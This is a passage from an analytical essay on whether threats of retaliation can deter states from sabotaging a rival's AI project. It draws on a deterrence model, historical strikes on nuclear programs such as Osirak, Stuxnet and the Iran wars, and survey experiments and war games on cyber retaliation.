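The attacker would also have to hit at least several dozen sites, many on the mainland of a nuclear power. The victim could then recover much of the loss by pooling its remaining chips. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of them to the leading company, which uses them only for AI research and not to serve customers. That nearly makes up for the computing power lost in a combined attack on data centers and chip production. After an attack on production alone, the leading project can end up with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

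Only a sustained campaign would cause a much longer delay, for example if the attacker destroyed 90 percent of the victim's computing power and then 90 percent of whatever the victim added each month. But such a campaign would also give the victim its best reason to retaliate, because retaliating might end the attacks.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker targets only computing power and its production, and leaves the researchers alone.
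- The victim pays whatever it takes to keep building on schedule, although private investors would probably take fright.
- AI speeds up AI research, so progress continues on the surviving chips. If this effect is weaker than the model assumes, an attack might cause a longer delay.
- China has about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power when the strikes occur.

The model does not cover hidden sabotage, and so has little to offer on the attacks that are hardest to deter.

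A few years' delay is worth most to a state that can use the time to catch up. China would find that difficult because it has such a small share of the world's computing power, and an attack on the factories that supply American companies would also reduce the chips that reach China. A state that struck first would make its rival an open enemy, and the rival would probably rebuild and harden its data centers. So for most governments, G looks modest for a missile strike, while a and r would both be high. Threats of retaliation should be able to deter such an attack unless the attacker believes that waiting means certain defeat.

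### Beliefs about the prize

How much a delay is worth depends on what leaders think AI will do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might go to war to keep a rival from getting ahead. The later RAND version is *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) quotes its four main variables in the AI newsletter *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

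These factors fit the model fairly well. The shift in power determines much of G, and the effectiveness of an attack is p. Retaliation makes up a large part of the cost. The threat is weaker if the potential attacker believes war is coming anyway, because holding back no longer seems to preserve peace.

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to passages Clark quotes, the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. The low estimate for war does not cover a quiet intrusion that the attacker hopes will never lead to one.

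The research also suggests that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In that case the leader would be the saboteur and the runner-up the victim. The leader's AI might already help it blunt the runner-up's retaliation, which would reduce C and make it harder for the runner-up to deter the attack.

Higher stakes raise G, but they also raise r because the victim has more reason to fight for its project, so an attack may not become more tempting. In the last row of the table, both triple and the required penalty stays at 600. If r had only doubled, the penalty would have had to exceed 900. The two may not keep pace for long, because r is a probability and can grow at most fivefold from 0.2, while G has no such limit. If the delay became worth 1,000 and the victim were certain to retaliate against any attacker it identified, C would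 still have to exceed 1,200, twice the original figure.

Higher stakes could even lower r. A victim that expected to finish its project soon might prefer to rebuild quietly and avoid a war until it was much stronger. Its rival would have to judge whether a government so close to success would retaliate in anger or wait.

The two governments may also disagree about the stakes. G depends on the attacker's beliefs, and r on what the attacker thinks the victim believes. Deterrence is weakest when the attacker is convinced that everything depends on AI but thinks the victim regards its AI companies as just another industry, and strongest when these beliefs are reversed. Clark asks whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI may become, since the knowledge could make an attack more likely. In this model, convincing the attacker's policymakers weakens deterrence by raising G, while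 convincing the victim's policymakers strengthens it by raising r, provided the attacker knows they are convinced.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may reduce the risk of preventive war for now. But it adds that a state might still find a rival's decisive advantage so unacceptable that it would gamble on nuclear war to prevent it, much as Washington did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

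A state that leads in AI can try to make its program look less frightening to rivals. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a response to MAIM, proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other. Believable assurances would reduce G, so a milder threat of retaliation would be enough to deter sabotage. They would also avoid the added risk of war that a larger threat might bring.

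### One analyst's odds

Delaney assigns probabilities to the main steps in the argument for MAIM, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If China does so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three steps will happen.

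That is the chance that MAIM works as described. The chance of a damaging attack is higher, at 42 percent, because it requires only the first two steps. In about 17 percent of all cases, China does serious damage and the United States does not back down.

The last step relies heavily on assumptions about American behavior. Delaney expects the American public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and thinks China might offer to limit its own AI in return. This suggests a fairly low r for severe retaliation. The 40 percent chance that the United States refuses to back down is at best an upper limit on r, because it includes cases in which the country keeps building in better-protected data centers without retaliating. A government that was prepared to negotiate could still impose milder retaliation, such as sanctions.

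The probabilities are one analyst's judgments. Delaney multiplies them as though they were largely independent, but notes that the American response also affects China's decision. China would be less likely to attack if it expected a strong reaction, particularly if the United States had publicly committed to one. If such a commitment cut the chance that a frightened China does serious damage from 60 percent to 30 percent, the overall chance of a damaging attack would fall from 42 percent to 21 percent. Delaney lists a commitment to severe retaliation among the policies for people who would rather see the United States race ahead than live under MAIM. But China might not believe the commitment if it shared Delaney's view that Washington would probably back down.

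## What have states done when their strategic programs were attacked?

No great power has yet disabled another's main AI project, so no government has faced the situation in which Delaney thinks Washington would probably back down. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear weapons programs, which also take years to build and frighten rivals long before they produce anything. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann surveys the countries that have bombed nuclear facilities or considered it, and finds that such attacks are relatively rare. The main recent cases are in the Middle East.

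| Attack | Attacker known? | Victim's response | How soon | More attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Yes, Israel announced it | Secret weapons program, no military retaliation | About three months | None until the 1991 Gulf War |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel suspected at once, confirmed in 2018 | No retaliation | – | No further strike on a reactor |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | United States and Israel suspected | Cyberattacks on US banks and perhaps Saudi Aramco (link inferred) | One to two years | Yes |
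| Killing of scientists, Iran, 2010–12 | Israel suspected | Bombs aimed at Israeli diplomats (link inferred) | A month after the last killing | Killings paused until 2020 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, April 2021 | Israel suspected | Higher uranium enrichment | Two days | Yes |
| Bombing of Iran, June 2025 | Yes, Israel and the United States | Missiles at Israel and a US base | Hours, then one day | Yes, in February 2026 |
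| War on Iran, from February 2026 | Yes, Israel and the United States | Missiles, drones and disruption of shipping | Within days | Yes |

### Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel expected Iraq to use for making plutonium. Saddam Hussein knew who had done it and had a large army, but he did not attack Israel. He was already at war with Iran, which had bombed the same site the previous September, and he was in a poor position to fight another enemy. Iraq complained to the UN Security Council, which condemned the raid.

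Saddam's lasting response to the Osirak raid was to seek the bomb in secret. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes an account that a fast, well-funded weapons program, hidden from international inspectors, began in September 1981. Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concludes that no such program existed before the raid. The attack also pushed Iraq onto a harder, slower technical route, but a decade later Iraq was close to having a weapon. Reiter doubts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the raid caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

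Israel faced very little retaliation in the ten years after it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel during the 1991 Gulf War, including a few toward Israel's own reactor at Dimona. But an American-led coalition was bombing Iraq by then, and Saddam hoped to split the coalition by drawing Israel into the war, so revenge for Osirak was at most part of his motive.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor at Al Kibar in eastern Syria, which American officials said North Korea had helped to build. Israel kept quiet about the strike, and Syria did not retaliate. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace, denied that the building had any nuclear purpose, bulldozed the ruins and put up another building on the site. Israeli officials had expected that President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier to do nothing if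 nobody humiliated him in public, and they seem to have been right.

Both governments could tell whose planes had attacked, so a in the earlier model was close to one in each case, but neither retaliated militarily. Attribution, the ability to establish who carried out an attack, did not give either government a good reason to start a war it expected to lose.

### Iran under hidden attack

The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and for months the operators seem to have blamed faulty equipment. After security researchers found the worm in 2010, Iran's president admitted only to limited problems. Press reports traced the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it.

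The cyberattacks that analysts usually describe as Iran's response came much later. From late 2011, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic and locked customers out of their accounts. In August 2012, malware wiped roughly 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks. A leaked National Security Agency document from 2013 described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear sector.

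The evidence that the Aramco attack was retaliation for Stuxnet is weaker. The Aramco attack more closely resembled one in April 2012 that wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry. The hackers gave other motives, including an anti-Islamic film and Saudi policy in the region. Western governments were also tightening sanctions on Iran's banks and oil exports that year, which could explain why Iran would target banks and an oil company. Tehran never claimed the attacks. Its silence lowered the risk of a counterattack, but Washington had to guess which offense Iran was punishing.

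Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, in some cases with magnetic bombs that motorcyclists stuck to their cars. About a month after the last killing, a motorcyclist attached a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car in New Delhi, and bombers also tried to hit Israeli diplomats in Georgia and Thailand. Iran denied involvement, but the similar method looks like deliberate revenge. The assassinations then stopped for eight years. The attacks on Israeli diplomats may have contributed to the pause, but serious nuclear negotiations between Iran and Washington began soon afterward and would explain it just as well.

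The next round of sabotage came on April 11, 2021, when an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. President Hassan Rouhani publicly called this an answer to the attack. The move also gave Iran more leverage in talks that had just opened in Vienna, so revenge was probably not the only motive.

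The advantages of this response for Iran were that it took only days, required no proof of who was responsible, and gave the saboteurs more of what they feared. It resembles the threat in the model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a state punishes a rival for racing by racing too. But Iran could respond this way only because enough of its centrifuges still worked, and an AI project that had lost most of its chips might be unable to speed up. The response also didn't stop the sabotage, and an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj that June.

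### Iran under open attack

On June 13, 2025, Israel openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed many of its generals and scientists. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities that evening and launched about 550 over the next twelve days. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. Iran responded the next day by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving enough warning for the defenders to prepare. Its security council said the number matched the number of bombs the Americans had used. The attack on the base killed nobody, and a ceasefire followed within a day.

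Schelling would have recognized the matching numbers as an attempt to respond in kind. They helped both governments stop fighting. Washington may also have learned from the response that it could bomb Iran's most valuable nuclear sites and suffer almost nothing in return.

Iran had threatened for years to retaliate for such an attack. One likely reason the threat failed is that the expected penalty had shrunk. Much of Iran's ability to retaliate depended on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group whose rockets could reach Israeli cities. But Hezbollah was also within easy reach of Israel, which had badly weakened it in the autumn of 2024. That December, Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, accepted that Israel might have the upper hand over Iran, but took Osirak as a warning against miscalculation.

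The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. President Trump's stated aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to making sure that it never got a nuclear weapon (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded on a much larger scale than before, sending missiles and drones against American bases and civilian infrastructure across the region, including, according to the Modern War Institute, commercial data centers. It also extended the war into the economic domain by disrupting shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes.

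Retaliation on this scale seems to have given Iran some bargaining power. In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that under its terms Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The memorandum gave the two governments 60 days to reach a final accord, a deadline that WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026) calls ambitious.

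Iran was still not safe after the truce, which was already breaking down by July 8, as Turse (2026) reported in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*. In late August, Iran's president was still defending the U.S. memorandum as the best way out of a stalled war, while the new head of the country's top security body was more defiant, according to PBS News' *Iran’s president says U.S. memorandum is best path out of stalled war* (2026). *Conflict With Iran*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), records an American naval blockade and further attacks on ships into October.

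The war has hurt the attackers too. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described it as draining American military stocks and political support, with Iran's nuclear program still unresolved. Washington may have underestimated C, the harm that retaliation would do, after Iran's mild response at Al Udeid. Or it may have expected roughly this much harm and thought the gain was worth it. Either way, Iran's willingness to retaliate did not prevent the attack.

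Iran's missile fire in 2026 is also weak evidence about whether states retaliate for damage to a strategic program. An air raid had just killed Iran's leader, so the government had many other reasons to fight and would probably have fired its missiles even if its nuclear sites had not been bombed.

### The strikes on China that Washington never made

Attacks that a state considered but never carried out may be more informative about deterrence, if the state left good records. The United States left such records from 1963 and 1964, when it considered attacking China's nuclear program before China could test a bomb. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it had a huge army, which American forces had fought in Korea a decade earlier.

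*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) is the fullest history of how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program. President John F. Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable", and one of his officials remembered him wishing aloud for "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (Unredacted, 2014) describes a diary kept by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, in which a similar idea came up at a White House meeting in June 1963. Both ideas would have let the United States escape blame, which suggests that Kennedy's circle worried about what would follow an open attack.

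The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recorded this worry in April 1963. They listed options against China that ranged from sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering memorandum, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it, that other countries would object, and that the United States would risk retaliation and escalation if it acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered. American officials therefore sounded out Moscow in May and July 1963 and again in September 1964, but the Soviets showed no interest each time.

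The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, goes through the likely Chinese responses one by one:

- An open American air strike might well provoke a non-nuclear attack on Taiwan. The United States would then have to hit back, at further political cost, or disappoint an ally.
- If the strike came during a war between China and India, China might look for "parallel destruction" and bomb an Indian nuclear reactor.
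- Even after China had built a few nuclear weapons, it would be "exceedingly unlikely" to use them in response to a non-nuclear strike. It would want to keep them to deter something worse.
- If commandos from Taiwan sabotaged a plant, China might prefer not to admit it. It might even make superficial repairs, so that American spy planes could not tell whether the raid had worked.

The last possibility resembles what Syria did 43 years later. It also helps explain why Johnson thought covert action was the most politically feasible option, though he did not rule out an attack on Taiwan in that case either.

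Retaliation was secondary to his first conclusion, which was that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify "great political costs or high military risks". A strike would set China back four or five years at best, and American intelligence could not be sure of finding every plant. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and believed they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou, but the bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, a plant they thought was unfinished. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have run all the risks and left the enrichment plant intact.

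In December 1964, after the Chinese test, Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, disagreed with Johnson in *Destruction of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Rathjens, 1964). He argued that even a weak country with a few bombs could do unacceptable damage to a strong one, and that destroying China's program might discourage other countries from starting their own. He did not claim that Johnson had exaggerated the danger of retaliation. They disagreed far more about how much a strike would gain (G in the model) than about C.

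On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, and Johnson agreed. He was also cautious because he was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam and was running for election as the candidate of peace. The next month, the CIA cancelled a spy flight over the test site mainly because an incident so close to the vote seemed too risky, according to the official diplomatic record, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, says only that the April study "may have been influential".

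Officials feared retaliation throughout the planning, and that fear was enough to dissuade them because they had also come to expect little from an attack. If they had still believed, as Kennedy did, that a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, the possible loss of some bases or an attack on Taiwan might not have stopped them. Leaders who expect superintelligence to settle the balance of power would be closer to Kennedy's view than to Robert Johnson's.

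### Other attacks that never came

North Korea offers a clearer example of deterrence. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defense secretary, was confident that a strike would destroy the reactor, but he expected it to start a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. Conventional weapons were protecting a nuclear program, which is the kind of cross-domain deterrence a state would need to prevent sabotage of its AI program. The United States also held back because North Korea agreed that October to freeze the reactor.

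India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s, and by most accounts Pakistan signaled that it would bomb Indian nuclear sites in return. India did not attack, and in 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Pakistan's threat was to retaliate in the same domain, which suited two neighbors whose nuclear programs were about equally vulnerable.

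The closest precedent for a clash between nuclear powers is from 1969, when the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear forces during fighting on the border between the two countries. China had working nuclear weapons by then. The Soviet Union never attacked those forces, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether it had meant to.

### How far this carries over to AI

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons and were weaker than their attackers, who could expect to win if the fighting spread. Neither the United States nor China could expect to win a wider war against the other, so the restraint of Iraq and Syria is weak evidence of how either would respond to losing its main AI project. The American papers of 1963 and 1964 are a better guide. They show that the United States took the risk of Chinese retaliation seriously even when China was poor and had no nuclear weapons.

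The list of attacks is also a biased sample, because states choose victims that seem unable to hit back and rarely announce that they have decided against a strike. Counting only the attacks that happened would make the threat of retaliation look like a poor deterrent even if it had prevented dozens of others. It is just as easy to credit deterrence for the absence of a strike that a government may have had little reason to launch anyway. Only internal documents can show why a government held back, and those from 1964 stayed secret for decades. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments can know whether fear of retaliation has already stopped an attack on an AI laboratory.

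With those limits, the cases suggest that Iran responded differently to open and hidden attacks. It answered bombing with missiles within hours or days. It answered covert sabotage later, either deniably or through its own nuclear program, and the sabotage continued. The attack on Aramco, if it was a response to Stuxnet, took two years. Such a delay may matter more for AI than it did for centrifuges, because the AI race could be over before the response comes.

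An American victim might find it harder to stay silent than Syria did. An AI company has investors, customers and thousands of employees, and some of them would notice that a major training run had failed. A Chinese project under tight state control could probably hide the damage better, which would make it easier for Beijing to do nothing.

The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a strike may halt a program temporarily but drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, as happened in Iraq. The same response would be a problem for MAIM because, as Barnett and Scher warn, it depends on rivals being able to see and reach each other's AI projects. A government that hid its data centers after a first attack, as Saddam hid his laboratories, could protect itself without retaliating.

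## What do experiments and war games show about the will to retaliate?

No historical case shows whether a country would respond differently to the same damage from a hacker and from a bomber, but researchers can invent such cases. In a survey experiment, they randomly give people different versions of the same story and compare the answers. In a war game, players act as a country's leaders and decide what to do in an imagined crisis. Participants don't face a real war, and hardly any of the stories involve an AI project. But researchers can change one feature of an attack at a time, whereas the raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran differed in dozens of ways.

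### The weapon or the damage

American officials have generally said that they would judge a cyberattack by its effects. In a 2019 study in the Journal of Cybersecurity, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether ordinary Americans do the same. They recruited almost 1,100 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market, and had each read about an attack on American infrastructure. Schneider's slides list nine versions, all about a power plant. The attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or a nuclear weapon, and each kind of attack caused economic damage in one version, deaths in another and radioactive fallout in a third.

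Kreps and Schneider found that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. When a hypothetical attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents were willing to retaliate with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional, and 62 percent if it was nuclear. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, only about 120 people read each version, so each figure could be off by about nine points. They report that the difference between cyber and physical attacks is statistically significant. The smaller gap between conventional and nuclear attacks could be chance.

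They suggest several reasons for the difference. No cyberattack had ever killed thousands of people, so respondents may have been unable to imagine how they would feel. It is harder to identify a hacker than a country that sends bombers. Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later, without explosions to frighten anyone. Kreps and Schneider also conclude that Americans would reject a nuclear response to a cyberattack as excessive.

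This gives a hacker a modest advantage. If r, the chance of retaliation in the earlier model, were proportional to public support, the drop from 55 to 42 percent would raise the penalty needed to deter the attack by about 30 percent. In the same model, hiding the attack better multiplied that penalty by five. And 42 percent is a lot of support for bombing another country, enough for a determined president to act on. A bigger worry for an AI company is that the imaginary hackers had killed thousands of people, while a ruined training run would probably kill nobody.

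Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, used a conjoint experiment to look more closely at how much the damage matters. This kind of experiment randomly varies several features of a scenario and estimates how much each one affects people's choices. Americans in the study favored answering a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but became more willing to escalate as damage and deaths increased. Polling by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs similarly found that the public still does not see cyberattacks as a reason for a conventional military attack, although 53 percent of Americans considered them a critical threat in 2010 and the share has since grown.

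These findings are reasonably consistent. The public sees a cyberattack as less serious than a bombing that does the same harm, and a deadly cyberattack as more serious than a harmless one. An attacker who wanted to avoid retaliation would therefore hack a data center without hurting anyone, which is also the easiest way to sabotage one quietly.

### Knowing who did it

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, think both sides of this argument have overlooked secrecy. Their survey experiment varied the weapon, the damage, how certain the government was about the attacker, and how long it took to discover the attack. Secrecy had the largest effect on support for retaliation. People were less willing to retaliate when an attack was discovered late or the attacker's identity remained in doubt, for both physical attacks and hacking.

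Doubt about who attacked may explain much of what Kreps and Schneider found. Participants who read that hackers struck a power plant may hesitate to retaliate because they assume nobody can be quite sure who sent the hackers, rather than because the weapon was a computer. Kreps and Schneider mention that hackers are hard to identify, but their experiment could not separate the effect of that difficulty from the effects of other differences between hacking and bombing.

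Hedgecock and Sukin contradict Leal and Musgrave on whether damage affects support for retaliation. They found high support whatever the scale of the attack, and no evidence that people judge attacks by their effects. This is hard to reconcile with earlier surveys they cite, in which the public supported retaliation for cyberattacks that killed people but preferred restraint in response to election interference. The results may differ because the studies described different ranges of damage. If every attack in a survey sounds serious, making some worse may not change many people's answers.

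All these studies would predict strong support for retaliating after a missile strike and weaker support after a hidden intrusion. They differ about cases such as a fire that an insider secretly starts at a chip factory, or a ruined training run that investigators trace to a foreign intelligence service within a week. If Hedgecock and Sukin are right, support for retaliation might be weak after the fire, despite the destruction, and strong after the ruined training run, even though nothing visible was broken. A government could then make its threats more believable by identifying attackers faster. If damage and deaths matter most, quick identification would help less, because the public might learn who ruined the training run and still not think it worth fighting over.

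Hedgecock and Sukin also polled 2,500 Americans about a real intrusion, the Russian hack of US government networks through SolarWinds software. *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, published in The National Interest, reports that over 57 percent preferred a non-offensive response. Support for retaliation seems lower here than in their experiment, but the poll asked which response people would "most prefer", and someone who prefers a mild response may still accept a harsher one. The SolarWinds hack was also espionage and caused no physical damage.

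Governments usually become certain about who attacked them gradually. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* examines this period of uncertainty, using a sample of 2,025 Americans. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives a typical question, in which participants compared two attacks on the United States. Intelligence agencies might be 70 percent certain that China was behind one and 40 percent certain that Britain was behind the other. The proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied.

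Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell, but *Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports that the size of the effect depended on the suspect and on the respondent's political party. Doubt reduced support for retaliation more when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival, because people relied on their existing views of the country. A Chinese saboteur could therefore expect somewhat less protection from weak evidence than a friendly country would get. This strengthens an American threat against China, but a public that readily believes the worst of a rival also makes the rival more likely to be blamed for other people's attacks. In the earlier model, a state that expects such blame has less reason to hold back.

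Denial may help an attacker even when it fools nobody. *Denying the Obvious* compares reactions to open attacks with reactions to attacks that are "covert in name only", where the target knows who did it but the attacker denies it. The denials made escalation less likely. An earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon had found no such effect, so the question isn't settled. If denial does work, a saboteur could easily use it, and it would still work if targets got better at identifying attackers.

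All these samples are American, so they are relevant to an American AI project but don't show how people in China would react, or how much Beijing would care. The survey results also apply only if the public hears about the attack, and it might not hear about a ruined training run.

### Officials who have to decide

Citizens do not order air strikes, but Hedgecock and Sukin cite research suggesting that public support can encourage a government to fight and public opposition can restrain it. War games can study people closer to the decision. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* in September 2025. In this report, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri describe games that put American policymakers in the middle of a deadly cyberattack, and conclude that policymakers have "no coherent framework" for thinking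 about cyber conflict.

According to the Republic of Agora's (2025) repost of the report, doubt about the attacker's identity severely hampered a rapid response. Players became slower and more tentative the less sure they were that a government was responsible. The problem was worst in a game about Russia. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". Players also argued about what would be proportionate, and the central question in every game was whether the United States was at war.

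The imaginary attacks in these games killed people, and officials who hesitated over them would probably hesitate longer over a failed training run, which they would first have to recognize as an attack. But the players may have been more cautious than real leaders would be with real casualties, an angry public and an election to win, and a slow response can still be severe. The games do show that officials and ordinary citizens have similar difficulty with doubtful evidence, so public ignorance does not fully explain the survey results.

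Other games suggest that officials would be reluctant to move from cyber to military retaliation. Kreps and Schneider write that, in crisis war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any level than to respond with military force. The Monkey Cage (2018) reports on war games and survey experiments in which cyber operations seemed to moderate crises. Marks (2019), in *The Cybersecurity 202*, described two more studies that found that states extremely rarely escalate a cyber conflict, let alone turn it into a conventional one. One reason might be that the American public would press its leaders to contain such a conflict.

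Researchers usually present this restraint as good news, and it does make cyber conflict less likely to spread into an accidental war. It also makes it harder for a government to deter hacking by threatening missile strikes, because a saboteur can infer that hacking is fairly safe. However, the real cyberattacks in these studies did limited harm, so governments had little reason to go to war over them. Nobody has tested whether the same restraint would hold after sabotage that ended a country's lead in AI.

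Schneider concludes that the United States should try to deter less, with more credible punishments. She suggests aiming threats at states and limiting them to specific targets. Following this advice, the US government might promise to retaliate only for attacks on a few of the largest training sites. That promise would be easier to believe, but an attacker could avoid retaliation by choosing other sites. She also reports no evidence from war games that cyber operations work as signals, partly because players found it hard to connect an operation with its effect. A victim that responded to sabotage only by hacking might therefore fail to convey its message.

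### Two nuclear powers in a crisis

The most ambitious of these games concerns nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at the Naval War College and Harvard, in Norway and Thailand, and elsewhere. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbor. Most players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and about 15 percent described themselves as cyber experts.

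In the opening scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising in a border region of the players' country, sends in security forces and announces that it now rules the region. It threatens to defend the region by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the next scenario, it invades the rest of the country and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons.

The researchers varied whether each side could hack the other's nuclear command system, which leaders use to order a launch. Some teams had an "exploit", a secret way in that would probably stop the neighbor from launching for an unknown length of time. Some learned from intelligence reports that the neighbor had such an exploit against them. Others were in both situations, and a control group was in neither.

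After losing the border region, most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions and used their armed forces defensively. About 40 percent launched cyberattacks on military targets and a third put nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons. Once the full invasion began, 85 percent ordered air attacks, 78 percent attacked at sea and 81 percent went on nuclear alert, but only 9 percent used nuclear weapons. A government that responds to the seizure of its own territory mainly with sanctions and protests seems unlikely to bomb another country for sabotaging a data center, unless it values the data center more than the territory.

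The hidden access had effects that many theorists had not expected:

| Nuclear choices | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On alert after the border seizure | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used nuclear weapons after the invasion | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams each, so the differences in alert rates could easily be due to luck. But every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, which is harder to dismiss. Vulnerable teams without an exploit became cautious, although many theorists had feared that a state would launch early if it thought hackers were about to disable its weapons. About half or more of the players on these teams said the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint, and one doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

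Leaders whose AI project has been hacked may have similar doubts about their military networks. A saboteur might therefore discourage retaliation by letting them suspect that those networks have been hacked too.

But some vulnerable teams responded more dangerously, by handing launch decisions to lower commanders or to machines. One team no longer trusted its own communications, so it ordered its commanders to launch a nuclear strike automatically if the enemy used nuclear weapons or successfully attacked the command system. It planned to tell the enemy about the order, and so to threaten nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack.

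After the border seizure, 45 percent of teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable themselves used it. Among teams that were vulnerable to the same attack, the share was about half that, so the possibility of a similar attack in return seems to have deterred some of them. The effect disappeared after the invasion, when 92 percent of the vulnerable teams used their exploit, compared with 82 percent of the others. Some players said they attacked because they were vulnerable and wanted to move before the enemy did.

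A state that feared permanent domination by a rival's AI would resemble the teams in the invasion scenario more than those that had lost a border region. If it behaved like the invasion teams, the prospect of being hacked in return would not deter it. The game provides less evidence about whether a threat in another domain would work, because it did not vary such threats.

The game has other limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. They made the exploit unusually powerful, and both countries were equally strong. Teams faced no live opponent and saw no consequences between scenarios, so reckless plans drew no response. Players were much more confident in their own hacking than in the enemy's, although the briefings described both in nearly the same words. Over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans during the invasion. If government planners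 share this overconfidence, a potential saboteur may overestimate p, the chance that its attack will work, and a threat that should deter it may fail.

### Exercises about AI rivalry

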